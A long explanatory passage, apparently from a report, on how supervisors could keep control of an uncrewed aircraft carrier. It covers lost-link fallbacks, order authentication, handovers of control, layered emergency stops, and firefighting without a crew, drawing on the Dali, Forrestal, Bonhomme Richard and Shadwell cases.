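An uncrewed carrier could get stuck in the same way if supervisors steered it remotely through a strait too crowded for its own navigation software and then lost contact. Under the rule Brettin and colleagues propose, the carrier would enter the strait only if it could get clear or anchor safely without help.

### When the link fails

"Lost link" can mean several things on a carrier. Supervisors may lose contact with the carrier while it can still talk to its aircraft, or the aircraft may lose contact with the carrier while supervisors can still reach both by satellite. Jamming may also cut off all communication. The hull, the aircraft and the weapons need different instructions because some can wait longer than others for contact to return.

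**The hull** can usually continue on its course when the link drops. Most faults are brief, and a carrier that swerved or stopped at every interruption would endanger nearby ships and disrupt any landing in progress. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out a similar risk for cars, since one that brakes when its connection drops may be hit from behind. The carrier might keep to its approved course for ten minutes, avoiding other ships, while trying its other links. It could hand over to the shore centre if it had lost contact only with the warship, or move to a prearranged waiting area or return towards the fleet if it had lost contact with everyone.

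The aircraft can hold only while their fuel lasts. The MQ-25 flies a planned mission and can complete it if its links fail, according to ADBR's *The US Navy’s Boeing MQ-25A Stingray unmanned tanker program advances*. It can also take new orders from a suitably equipped crewed aircraft. In April 2021, Boeing showed Navy officials a simulation in which jamming cut the drone off from its controller on the carrier, Breaking Defense reported. The drone worked with an E-2D, the Navy's radar and command aircraft, without an operator on the surface, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Demos MQ-25 MUM-T Capabilities Without Ground Control Comms* (2021). The simulation suggests that someone in the air could take over the drone, but it does not show that the link would survive real jamming.

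For the example ship, completing the mission works only if the aircraft can find their carrier. If the ship heads for a waiting area while its aircraft return to its old position, some may run out of fuel before they find it. The ship and aircraft therefore need matching lost-link plans, with an airfield ashore as a fallback where one is in range.

The weapons should return to a safe condition where possible. Robots would stop bringing them up from the magazine and would not begin any new loading. An armed aircraft without a valid approval would disable its weapons release, and only a fresh order would restore it. Disabling release is safer than dropping the weapons into the sea, which cannot be undone and may hurt someone. Defence against an incoming missile would need separate instructions, because a carrier that disarmed itself completely would encourage an attack. The MQ-25 is a tanker,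 so its lost-link behaviour provides no precedent for handling weapons.

*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) criticizes systems that simply halt, wait or follow a fixed script after losing contact. It proposes AI that temporarily takes responsibility, reports its confidence and hands control back gradually. Such software might handle unforeseen faults better, but the more freely it adapted, the less supervisors would know about where the ship had gone and what it was doing. Allowing that freedom seems unwise for weapons but more reasonable for avoiding traffic.

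### Jamming as a remote control

An enemy who learns how the ship behaves after losing contact can trigger that behavior by jamming its communications. If the ship stops, it becomes a stationary target. If it heads for a fixed meeting point, a submarine can wait there. If the aircraft all return to the carrier, jamming ends their missions, and the enemy can follow them back to the ship. If the ship continues on its course, the enemy can work out roughly where it will be in ten minutes.

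George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* favours standard lost-link procedures in civil aviation. It notes that procedures differ between makers and operators, which makes uncrewed aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict. A navy wants its own people, but not its enemies, to be able to predict what the ship will do when it loses its link.

If jamming cut its communications, the carrier could keep its collision avoidance predictable and its destination secret. Before sailing, the supervisors and the carrier would receive the same list of four waiting areas and a secret code that selected one for each day. An enemy with a single submarine would have a one-in-four chance of choosing the right area. The code could also vary how long the ship waited before changing course. The enemy would still gain something from jamming, because it would interrupt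 the supervisors' work.

A navy may also choose not to transmit, because every transmission gives an enemy a chance to locate the sender. Captains of crewed warships sometimes switch off their radios and radars for that reason. *Boeing conducts first manned-unmanned teaming event with MQ-25 tanker* (2021) describes a fighter pilot on the way to a target who messages the tanker directly, asking it to meet the fighter somewhere else, to avoid calling the carrier and losing surprise. The tanker has to recognize that the message overrides its plan and that it comes from a crewed aircraft.

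The example ship could keep its receivers on while transmitting nothing. Supervisors could then send orders, preferably by satellite so that the warship's own signals did not reveal the group, but the carrier would not confirm them. Until the silence ended, supervisors would have to send only orders whose failure they could tolerate. The carrier would also need to have the planned length of the silence in its instructions, or it might treat an hour without contact as a lost link and turn for home.

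### Proving that an order is genuine

An enemy can jam orders or replace them with false ones, which is called *spoofing*. To guard against spoofing, the console can calculate a short code from each order, the time, a serial number and a secret key. The carrier repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes differ. An enemy without the key cannot forge a valid order. If an enemy records a real order and sends it again, the carrier rejects it because it has already used that serial number. If order 41 arrives after order 42, the carrier can discard order 41 as out of date.

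The authentication code proves only that the sender had the key. The wrong person could have been at the console, or boarders could have captured the warship. The IMO's code for cargo ships requires a separate way to cut off a control centre whose security has failed. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another secure location, and the suspect centre can reconnect only after someone has checked it.

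Without forging an order, an enemy could make the carrier turn by itself by sending a false position report from an imaginary ship. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) describes a newer ship-tracking system that adds authentication, under rules IMO expects to take effect in January 2028. Until position reports can be trusted, the carrier should check them against its own radar and cameras.

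### When the supervising ship is lost

Control sometimes has to move between teams that can still talk to each other. A planned transfer from the warship to shore might take several minutes. The shore team would receive the carrier's position and faults, each aircraft's fuel state and every weapon's status, and read back the important items. The warship would release control, the carrier would accept control from the shore centre, and both teams would see the change on their screens. The shore team should have to renew approval for any attack already approved, since its members did not judge the target.

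IMO's code requires that a transfer of control never leave the ship without a controller or with two places controlling it at once. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 4* addresses the same concern in its checklist for recovering an uncrewed vessel, which includes the question of whether the support team or the main centre has control during the recovery.

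The harder case is a warship that sinks or loses power before it can release control. Shephard raised the question in October 2026, after the *Roosevelt* deployed with an uncrewed vessel. Before the example carrier sailed, the navy could store an order of authority aboard it: the warship first, then a named escort with its own control station, then the shore centre. An airborne controller could manage the aircraft temporarily but would not take over the ship. Each would have its own key, because a key held only on the warship would be lost if the warship sank.

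The escort would hold a key from the first day, so before taking control it should also have to show that its turn had come. The carrier might accept the escort after ten minutes of silence from the warship, provided the shore centre confirmed the change with a second key. Requiring two keys makes a stolen one less dangerous, but it also lets an enemy who can jam the shore centre block the handover. The navy might therefore let the escort take over navigation with its own key and require both keys for weapons.

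If the warship controlling the carrier is silent for ten minutes, the carrier cannot determine whether the warship has sunk or is being jammed. If an escort takes over and the warship's radio then recovers, both ships will hold valid keys, and each captain may think they control the carrier. Computer engineers face the same problem when two machines try to run one database, and they often solve it by numbering each period of control. If the warship had period seven, the escort's takeover would start period eight, and the carrier would reject any later order marked seven. To regain control, the warship would have to request it again, which would start period nine. Aircraft that were out of contact during the change would need the new number from the carrier before they accepted orders from the escort.

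Numbering settles who is in charge, but several people on the same watch can still give conflicting orders. A veto resolves most of these conflicts. If one supervisor orders a launch and another forbids it, the launch does not happen. Steering may have no such cautious option. If one supervisor ordered a turn to port and another a turn to starboard, obeying neither could cause the collision both were trying to avoid, so the carrier should accept steering orders only from the ship-control supervisor.

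## Emergency shutdown and why stopping everything is not safe

A supervisor who no longer trusts some part of an uncrewed carrier needs a way to stop that part. A single switch that cuts the power, like the red button on a factory machine, could not make the carrier safe, because the ship keeps moving after its engines stop and some of its aircraft may be in the air. The carrier instead needs several *emergency stops*, each a command or device that halts one function, such as weapons, flight operations, robots or propulsion, without relying on the software that normally runs it.

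### What goes off with the power

A blackout on the container ship *Dali* near Baltimore on 26 March 2024 shows how much of a large ship depends on electricity, even with a crew aboard. About three ship lengths from the Francis Scott Key Bridge, circuit breakers opened and cut the power, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB: Dali Lost Electrical Power Because Breakers Opened*. The generators were still running but were disconnected from the rest of the ship. Without electric pumps to supply oil and coolant, the main engine shut down automatically and never restarted. The rudder stuck amidships until an emergency generator started and powered one steering pump. The ship hit the bridge, which collapsed.

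The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the blackout to one loose signal wire, whose label had kept it from fitting properly into its terminal. The crew quickly restored power but lost it again moments later because the generators ran short of fuel. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the pump feeding the generators had to be restarted by hand, which would have meant going below in complete darkness.

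The example ship has no crew aboard, so if a pump or breaker had to be reset by hand, the carrier would stay without power until a boat crossed from the warship, which takes 40 minutes in good weather. The NTSB's final report lists as a safety issue how ships arrange their machinery and electrical systems to recover steering and power after a blackout. That arrangement matters even more on a ship that has to recover by itself.

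Cutting all power would also stop the fire pumps, the pumps that remove floodwater, the navigation lights and the radar. It would shut off the radios that supervisors would need to order the power back on. Other ships would have to avoid an unlit hull of 40,000 tons. If it drifted at two knots towards a shore five nautical miles away, it would run aground in two and a half hours. The aircraft could keep moving, and so could the deck robots, which run on their own batteries.

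### Seven separate stops

The example ship could have seven stops, which supervisors could use separately or together. This sketch uses the same six posts as the warship's watch team.

| Stop | Trigger | Who may order it | What must keep running | How people reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit weapons | Doubt about a target or approval; signs of an intruder in the network | Any supervisor | Magazine cooling and sprinklers; weapon sensors | The commander and weapons authority agree, then approve each attack afresh |
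| Halt launches | Obstructed deck, fire, or a fault in the landing system | Any supervisor | Landings, deck lights and contact with aircraft in flight | The air supervisor resumes once the person who called the halt agrees |
| Freeze deck robots | A robot moves without orders, or people are about to come aboard | Any supervisor | Brakes, cameras and firefighting robots | The deck-robot supervisor releases one area at a time |
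| Take manual control of navigation | A turn or change of speed that nobody ordered; a false position | Ship-control supervisor or commander | Steering, engines, radar, cameras and the radio link | The ship-control supervisor hands back control after checking the software against radar |
| Stop propulsion | Someone near the propellers, an engine-room fire, or a collision that steering cannot prevent | Ship-control or engineering supervisor | Generators, steering, fire pumps, lights, radios and anchors | The engineering supervisor restarts once the ship-control supervisor confirms that the water is clear |
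| Isolate a computer | Contradictory outputs or signs of tampering | Engineering supervisor or commander | A backup controller, the sensors and the computer's own records | The commander reconnects it after tests with its outputs unplugged |
| Remove all power | Work on the main switchboard, or an electrical fire that nothing else has stopped | Commander, with the engineering supervisor's agreement | Battery-powered fire detectors, lights, a radio and a position beacon | People aboard restart the emergency generator, then one system at a time |

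A mistaken halt to launches delays them by a few minutes, so any supervisor may order one. Cutting all power by mistake could lead to the loss of the ship, so it requires two people. An order to inhibit weapons should not disable the defence against incoming missiles unless the commander specifically names it, because a supervisor worried about one doubtful target should not be able to disarm the ship by accident.

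Freezing the robots can be dangerous, depending on what they are doing. A 15-ton aircraft on a deck tilted six degrees pulls downhill with a force of about 1.6 tons. If a robot is towing that aircraft when the freeze order arrives, its brakes have to hold the load until another machine can chain the aircraft down. A robot halfway through fuelling may leave a full hose across the deck, and one carrying a missile may leave it beside a fire. The ship therefore needs two kinds of freeze order. One applies the brakes at once and is used when a person is in the way. The other lets each robot close its valve, secure its aircraft or return its weapon before it stops.

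Switching to manual control stops only the software, and a supervisor still has to steer the ship over a radio link. If that link failed after the takeover, neither the software nor the supervisor would be steering, so a simple backup controller should hold the last safe course until someone takes control again.

Isolating a computer means disconnecting it from the machinery it controls, which does not always require switching it off. A computer left running with its outputs disconnected cannot move the rudder, but engineers can still read its memory to find out what went wrong. Cutting the power might erase that memory.

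### Eight aircraft and 50 minutes of fuel

Suppose the example ship is heading into a 10-knot wind at 20 knots with eight aircraft airborne, each with 50 minutes of fuel left. The ship begins a turn nobody ordered and reports a position two nautical miles from where the warship's radar shows it. The sea is clear for several miles around. The nearest usable airfield is 150 nautical miles away, and the aircraft fly at 400 knots.

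The supervisors could act in this order:

1. In the first minute, the ship-control supervisor takes manual control, which disconnects the navigation software from the rudder and engines, and steadies the ship on a safe course.
2. At the same time, the air supervisor halts launches and keeps the eight aircraft close by. The weapons authority inhibits weapons, because a two-mile error could send an attack to the wrong ship.
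3. By minute three, the warship has sent the aircraft the carrier's true position from its own radar, so that they don't fly to an empty patch of sea.
4. By minute five, the engineering supervisor has isolated the navigation computer and checked whether the landing system relies on the same faulty position. The deck robots keep working until the landing area is clear, then stop.
5. By minute ten, the carrier is heading into the wind again and the first aircraft lands, starting with the one that has least fuel in reserve. The others follow two minutes apart, and the eighth lands at minute 24 with 26 minutes of fuel.
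6. After the last landing, the supervisors slow the ship and, if they need to, stop propulsion while they look for the fault.

The most urgent deadline is for diverting to the airfield, and it comes before the fuel runs low. The flight there takes 22.5 minutes, so an aircraft has to leave by about minute 17 to arrive with ten minutes of fuel in reserve. By then, if all has gone well, four aircraft are on deck and the other four can still divert. If the engineering supervisor finds at minute five that false satellite signals caused the error, and the landing system depends on the same signals, all eight should divert while they still can.

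If the ship had a single off switch that worked by radio, and someone used it as soon as the turn began, the landing guidance, deck lights and steering would fail together. A boat from the warship would arrive at minute 40 at the earliest, leaving engineers at most ten minutes to climb aboard, find the fault, restart the ship and turn it into the wind. They would almost certainly fail. The aircraft could still divert if the warship reached them directly by radio before minute 17. But if the nearest airfield were more than about 270 nautical miles away, none of the eight could reach it with ten minutes of fuel in reserve, and the navy could lose a third of the ship's aircraft to a fault that manual steering would have corrected.

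Stopping only the propulsion would do less damage, since the lights and radios would stay on, but it would make landing harder. When the ship is moving at 20 knots into a 10-knot wind, an aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots lands at 110 knots relative to the deck. If the ship stops, that rises to 130 knots, and the arresting gear has to absorb about 40 per cent more energy. A ship without propulsion also tends to swing sideways to the wind and roll.

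Stopping the engines at once would be right if, for example, the turn had pointed the carrier at a ferry two nautical miles away and manual control had failed. The supervisors would then have six minutes to prevent a collision, and they should stop propulsion even if they lost all eight aircraft.

### Operating limits and fallback states

Supervisors can choose among these stops quickly only if someone has decided before the voyage when each function may run and what the ship will do otherwise. The most detailed international guidance on this is the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

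IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The code would probably not bind navies, because IMO plans to add it to its main safety convention, SOLAS, which does not cover warships. In the meantime, governments will submit data on how the voluntary code is working, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). Those data could include some of the first records of how well large ships operate when their automation fails.

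Under the code, each automated function has *operating limits*, the stated conditions in which it should work. A camera system, for example, may have a maximum wave height. Designers must base these limits on a risk assessment, and the function must be able to detect when it is outside them. The ship as a whole has a wider set of limits, which the code calls its operational envelope.

If spray blinds the example ship's cameras, that function has left its operating limits, but the ship can continue on radar, perhaps more slowly. The code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails in a busy shipping lane, the ship has left its envelope and must enter a *fallback state*, a pre-planned condition of reduced risk. The code defines an unsafe state as being outside the envelope and not in a fallback state. If the planned fallback is not enough, the operators use contingency plans.

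Under the code, designers must define each fallback state in advance, including how the ship enters and leaves it, and people must be able to test these steps. The ship must notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. Depending on the risk, it may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. The code also calls for an autonomous ship's electrical system to keep essential equipment working in fallback states and emergencies, so a fallback cannot simply cut the power.

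The right fallback for a carrier would depend on where it was and what it was doing. In shallow water it could anchor. Under the IMO code, anchors should work automatically or by remote command for this purpose. In deep water with no aircraft up, it could slow down and keep its bow towards the waves. In a narrow strait it might have to keep going until it was clear. With aircraft in the air, it would hold a steady course into the wind until the last one had landed or diverted. The code has no rules for aircraft operations, so a navy would have to write and test its own.

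Research on remotely driven cars supports treating a halt as one option among several. Brettin and colleagues point out that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because the result depends on what is around the vehicle. They would use a dedicated system to bring the vehicle to a safer condition. The rule that would keep the carrier out of a crowded strait it could not leave unaided would also limit launches. The carrier could launch an aircraft only while it could still recover that aircraft without the main navigation software, or while the aircraft had enough fuel to reach an airfield.

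### Taking control under the IMO code

The code defines an override as taking over control of a function, so its remedy for bad navigation software is to have a person or another system steer. The means of overriding should be simple to operate and independent of the system it controls, and should let someone take control immediately. If the navigation system fails, the crew or remote operators must have another way to operate the ship safely.

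A 2024 draft, quoted by Christensen and colleagues, described navigation automation as "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted text drops "at all times" and requires that people can override the automation from the places that can control navigation. An uncrewed ship could never have fully met the draft, because a remote supervisor cannot override a ship that cannot receive the order. The adopted wording is more realistic, but it does not cover the loss of every link, when the ship can rely only on its fallback state.

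The code also requires that one human master be responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the software is doing, and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several people may hold the post in turn during a voyage. The master and other designated operators should be able to take control for as long as an emergency lasts.

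That last rule would be awkward to apply on the example ship. If two engineers crossed by boat to repair a pump, the master would have to leave the consoles on the warship and go with them to a ship with no living space and perhaps no bridge. A navy that borrowed the code might prefer to put an officer in charge of the visitors and give that officer the power to freeze robots and stop machinery.

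No single person could operate all seven stops while supervising 54 machines, so the master would have to share the authority to use them. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee decided that the code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties at this stage. A navy would therefore have to decide who may order each stop, and practise until everyone knows whose job it is without hesitating.

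### Making sure a machine is off

Jeans described two drone-boat accidents in US Navy tests in 2025. The one with the clearer lesson for emergency shutdown happened when a drone boat under tow capsized its support boat. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The spokesperson did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command.

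People towing a boat reasonably expect its engine to stay off. But a stopped engine may still be able to start, and a console may use the same word for an engine that is stopped and one that cannot start. To address this, the IMO code requires that people be able to isolate a system, and verify that it is isolated, before they begin maintenance. It also calls for measures to prevent machinery from starting remotely or by itself while anyone is working on it.

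A supervisor who had ordered the example ship's propellers to stop would need better evidence that they had stopped than a message from the engine controller, since the controller might be the part that had failed. A separate sensor on each shaft could show whether it was turning, and the warship's radar could show whether the carrier was slowing. If nobody was near the propellers, the supervisor could then send a start order and check that nothing happened. Before a diver went into the water, someone would still have to open a physical switch or close a fuel valve, lock it and keep the key.

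The other accident, the July collision with a stalled boat, shows that a stopped machine can be a danger. In The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025), the moving boat appears to have continued on its course after hitting the stalled one. On a flight deck, freezing one robot should automatically mark off the area around it, warn the other robots and close the landing area if the frozen robot is inside it.

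It is uncertain how far these accidents apply to a carrier. Both involved small craft, the finding about the command was preliminary, and Jeans's account of the causes rests on an unnamed source. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Pentagon did not say why, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

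### What makes a stop independent

A stop that runs on the navigation computer will fail when that computer does, so engineers give the stop its own equipment. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) proposes a design with two controllers for autonomous ships. The main controller runs the sophisticated software, and a backup with simpler software monitors it. If the main controller stops sending data on time or sends a dangerous command to the steering or engines, the backup disconnects the main controller's power, takes the vessel to the nearest safe point and alerts the control station.

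The backup has its own power supply and communications, and strong physical barriers separate it from the main controller. Engineers can update the main software by radio, but they have to plug in a cable to update the backup. A hacker who took over the main controller remotely therefore couldn't use a remote update to alter the backup that monitors it. The drawback on an uncrewed carrier is that correcting a mistake in the backup means waiting for port or sending someone across by boat.

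Arnaoot also gives an example of how quickly a backup may have to act. Two boats are heading straight at each other, each at 10 metres a second, and a laser sensor detects the other boat at 100 metres. They would collide in five seconds, or two and a half with a safety factor of two. Detecting the movement, changing the controls and making an emergency stop take 2.4 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds for a decision. A remote operator who needs more than 20 seconds to take over could not prevent the collision. A carrier has longer-range sensors but takes much longer to turn, so its backup would also have to begin some manoeuvres before a person had understood the problem.

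The design is for a small test boat, and Arnaoot does not report a trial of it. It also does not address what happens if both controllers receive the same false position. Separate computers offer little protection against this when they share a sensor, but the example ship's backup could use radar and a gyrocompass instead of satellites. Arnaoot would let the backup restore power to the main controller once it was working properly again. On a carrier, a person should make that decision, because a computer that has been tampered with may behave normally for a while.

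Shared causes make it much more likely that the navigation software and the emergency stop will fail together. Suppose the software fails on one day in 100, and the stop fails one time in 100 when someone needs it. If the two failures are independent, they will coincide about once in 27 years. If one software failure in ten comes from something that also disables the stop, such as a flooded cable duct or a surge in a shared power supply, they will coincide about once every two and a half years. A separate cable route on the other side of the ship might therefore prevent more of these double failures than a better computer would.

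The radio path should be separate too. A stop order is short enough for a narrow, slow channel, so the ship could have a receiver and antenna used only for these orders. The receiver would run on a battery and connect by wire to the switches that halt launches, disable weapons release or disconnect the navigation computer from the rudder. It would need to check that each order was genuine, using keys kept off the main network.

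Equipment used only for emergency stops can also break without anyone noticing. If a relay in the stop channel sticks about once in ten years and the navy tests it every year, the fault will go undetected for six months on average, and the stop will not work about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. The supervisors could test the weapons and robot stops during quiet hours at sea, but they should test cutting all power only in port with engineers aboard.

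### A stop that an enemy cannot use

A shutdown command that is easy to send is also easy to misuse. If one short radio message could halt the carrier's engines, an enemy would work hard to learn how to send it. Requiring three officers and a long exchange of codes would make misuse harder, but the command might then arrive too late to prevent a collision.

Designers can make a function stop when an order arrives or when a regular signal from the warship disappears. Jamming blocks a stop order but triggers a stop that depends on losing the signal. The example ship could use loss of signal to halt weapons loading and new launches, because an unnecessary stop there would mainly cause delay. Steering and propulsion should stop only on an order, since otherwise a jammer could leave the ship adrift. Robots that clear the landing area should also keep working without the signal while aircraft are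 waiting to land.

The number of people needed for each order also matters. Suppose the warship, an escort and the shore centre each hold a key, and each is out of contact 1 per cent of the time.

| Keys needed | How often the order would be impossible | What a thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | About one time in a million | One key |
| Any two of three | About 0.03 per cent of the time | Two keys |
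| All three | About 3 per cent of the time | Three keys |

Requiring any two of the three looks like a good rule for stopping propulsion when no collision is close, but jamming could cut off all three together, as with the radio links. For a stop that has to work within seconds, one key on the warship would be better, with some other limit on the harm a stolen key could do. Scuttling would need stricter protection than any of these stops, because nobody could reverse it.

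The navy could design the ship without a radio command to cut all power. Supervisors could still cut off one part of the electrical network at a time, but the main switches would work only by hand, so an enemy could not black out the ship without boarding it. The disadvantage is that an electrical fire in the main switchboard might burn for 40 minutes before anyone arrived to open the switches.

An enemy who sent one false stop order could then jam communications so that the supervisors could not reverse it. To limit the damage, designers might make a propulsion stop expire after 20 minutes unless someone renewed it. When it expired, the backup controller would restart the engines and steer clear of danger. But an engine that restarts by itself could kill a diver or capsize a boat alongside. Before anyone worked near the propellers, the repair team would have to lock the engines off by hand,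 with a switch that no radio order or timer could override.

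## Fire, flooding and boarding with nobody aboard

An emergency stop can halt a robot or an engine, but it cannot put out a fire, plug a hole in the hull or remove an intruder. Sailors do that work on today's carriers, and it is one of the main reasons to keep a few dozen people aboard. Two fires on crewed ships and a series of US Navy tests with real flames give some idea of how strong that reason is.

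### Fuel, weapons and moving aircraft

*Defiant* can carry up to 60 tonnes of payload, Naval Technology reports, and has no aircraft. If each of the example ship's 24 aircraft held six tons of fuel, that would add 144 tons to the fuel in the ship's own tanks, all of it in thin aircraft tanks that a fragment could puncture. A fire in one corner of the hangar might go from a minor problem to a disaster within an hour if robots had parked a fuelled and armed aircraft there.

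A carrier has hundreds of compartments, connected by ducts, pipes and cable runs that can carry smoke. Heat also passes through steel, so a fire can ignite bedding or paper in the room above without any flame getting through.

### USS *Forrestal*, 1967

On 29 July 1967 the American carrier *Forrestal* was off Vietnam, about to launch aircraft, when a stray electrical signal fired a rocket from a parked fighter. The rocket ruptured another aircraft's fuel tank, and at least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the burning fuel. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*, the head of the firefighting team reached the bomb with a hand-held extinguisher 54 seconds after the fire began.

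The firefighting team thought it had about ten minutes before the bombs exploded because, as Cox (2017) explains in *H-008-6*, it had trained with a newer type of bomb. The Navy was using up the newer bombs faster than factories could make them, and the day before the fire, the ship had taken on bombs more than ten years old. The captain considered them a serious hazard, but throwing them overboard would have meant cancelling the day's mission. One exploded 94 seconds into the fire and killed almost the whole team, and another exploded nine seconds later. About 40,000 gallons of jet fuel burned, some of it pouring through holes in the deck into the sleeping quarters. The last fire below decks went out at four the next morning.

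The fire aboard USS Forrestal killed 134 people, 50 of them where they slept, and injured 161. It destroyed 21 aircraft and damaged 40. The Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* puts the cost at more than $130 million. Investigators concluded that nobody aboard was directly responsible, but named poor and outdated technical documents as a contributing cause.

The same bombs would have exploded just as quickly on an uncrewed ship. A supervisor on another warship might need 30 seconds to understand the alarm and respond, and no robot could reliably cross a crowded deck in the minute that remained. Fixed sprays could start in time because software could open their valves at once. The Navy began installing such systems after the fire, to wash flight decks with water or foam.

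Untrained hose teams on *Forrestal* made the fire worse by washing away foam that others had laid, which let the fuel catch fire again. But sailors also pushed bombs over the side from the hangar deck, which would be hard for machines to do in thick smoke. The Navy responded by training every sailor to fight fires. A fire on the carrier *Enterprise* in 1969 killed 28 people, but Cox writes that the crew contained it faster, partly because of that training and partly because the ship had no old, unstable bombs aboard.

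### USS *Bonhomme Richard*, 2020

The amphibious assault ship *Bonhomme Richard* was the size of the example ship, about 40,000 tons. It was in San Diego for maintenance, with sailors aboard, when a fire started in a vehicle hold on 12 July 2020. The fire burned for nearly five days and spread to 11 of the ship's 14 decks. GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the damage at over $3 billion. The Navy scrapped the ship 17 years early. Nobody died, but more than 60 people needed treatment for minor injuries, according to MarineLink.

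The ship had a foam system that a sailor could start with one button. Nobody pressed the button, and none of the crew members investigators interviewed knew where it was or what it did, The Maritime Executive reports. The system was partly out of order, but investigators thought it would still have put foam near the source of the fire, according to 19FortyFive. For more than two hours, the crew barely discussed using the system.

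Professional firefighters were slow too. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) found that the base fire service took 35 minutes after arriving to get a hose line to the hold. The investigation blamed the ship's condition, the crew's training, poor coordination with firefighters ashore and weak oversight by commanders, and named 36 people for possible disciplinary or other action. The Navy and a federal agency attributed the fire to arson by a crew member, but the sailor the Navy accused was acquitted, Breaking Defense reports.

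The ship's heat detection was also out of action, and 87 per cent of its fire stations were in inactive maintenance status that morning, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A heat sensor wired to the foam system might have saved the ship within minutes if the equipment had been working. But nobody had kept it ready, so automation would have failed for the same reason the crew did.

Leaving people off at sea would also do little about fires in port. GAO found that 13 of the 15 major fires on US Navy ships between May 2008 and July 2020 broke out during maintenance. An uncrewed carrier in a shipyard would have many welders aboard, and its fixed firefighting systems would sometimes be switched off. It would have no resident crew to patrol it at night, so the navy would have to provide a fire watch from somewhere else.

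### Automated firefighting on a test ship

The US Naval Research Laboratory studies damage control by setting fires aboard ex-USS *Shadwell*, a retired landing ship. Between 1998 and 2001 it ran tests there to find out how many people a destroyer needs for damage control. The scenarios included missile damage, with blocked doors, several fires and a break in the fire main (the pipe that carries seawater to the hoses).

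A destroyer then had about 110 people assigned to damage control. *Results of 1998 DC-ARM/ISFE Demonstration Tests* (Williams, Tatem and colleagues, 2000) concluded that 70 could do the work with existing equipment and better procedures. By 2001 the laboratory had added valves that could find and isolate a broken pipe, fine water mist sprays, cameras, and software that monitored the ship and operated much of the equipment. *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003) put the number at 45 with these additions.

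Automation helped most with the fire main. In 2001 the software isolated the break and restored pressure elsewhere in just over a minute. Sailors working by hand in 1998 had taken more than 13 minutes. Sajdak and Skahen's *Recoverability Effectiveness by In-situ Automation of Distributed System Designs* puts the manual time at over 20 minutes. A firefighter's air lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so after a manual repair the first team could do little before it had to leave.

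Cooling the rooms around the fire to stop it spreading took about one minute with water mist and eight and a half with hoses. Automation made less difference to the main fire. The teams put it out in 37 minutes in 2001, compared with 62 in 1998 and a goal of 33, although a summary table in the 2003 report gives 32.

People did most of the remaining damage control. In the test of 26 September 2001, investigators walked through the ship feeling doors and decks for heat. In an engine room, they found water that the software had not reported, and a team took about 16 minutes to plug the hole. Another team used a torch to cut its way to the main fire because the door had jammed. An uncrewed ship would need robots for each of these jobs, or a design that made the jobs unnecessary.

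The software also made mistakes. The researchers had fed it some false sensor readings to imitate battle damage, and in one test it turned on the mist in a room that was not burning. The officer in charge checked the room on camera and corrected the error. A remote supervisor of an uncrewed warship could do the same while the link worked. In some tests the control system locked up, which would be far more serious with nobody aboard to take over by hand.

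These results support a much smaller damage-control crew, but they do not show that a ship can do without one. The fires involved wood and sprayed fuel, with no aircraft or bombs. The results also raise a problem for the idea of a small resident crew. A destroyer with less than a quarter of the example ship's displacement still needed 45 people for damage control alone. Nearly all of a carrier's crew of 48 would have to be firefighters to match that.

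### Robots and machinery without maintenance

In November 2014 a humanoid robot called SAFFiR, built at Virginia Tech with Navy funding, took part in a trial aboard *Shadwell*. It walked over uneven floors, used a heat-sensing camera to find overheated equipment and put out a small fire with a hose. Researchers gave it instructions from a computer. The trial was a useful start, but the fire and the room had been prepared, and the robot didn't face the flooding and wreckage of the missile tests.

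Robots inside a steel hull would also need a dependable way to receive orders. The sailors' portable radios failed repeatedly in the *Shadwell* tests, so teams had to repeat some reports and lost others. A robot could trail a cable, but the cable might snag on debris. Fixed antennas in each compartment would work until the fire destroyed them.

An engine failure can make a small fire or leak serious, because the pumps depend on the engine's power. In its defence act for fiscal 2021, the US Congress required the engines and generators intended for large uncrewed ships to run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair before the Navy could move the programme forward. Engines from more than one maker have since passed this test.

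A single pass is only limited evidence of reliability. If faults occur at random, an engine that averages one every 720 hours has a 37 per cent chance of passing the 720-hour test. One clean run gives 90 per cent confidence only that the average time between faults is above about 310 hours. To have a 90 per cent chance of running for a year without a fault, a single engine would need to average about 83,000 hours between faults. Spare engines would greatly reduce the average required, unless a shared cause stopped them all.

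Refuelling is the best example so far of a routine job done with nobody on the receiving ship. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes a first trial between two experimental vessels, *Ranger* and *Mariner*. People aboard *Ranger*, the receiving vessel, only watched. *Defiant* rehearsed refuelling the following September with nobody aboard. The procedure stays close to the one supply-ship crews already use, so that they have little new to learn.

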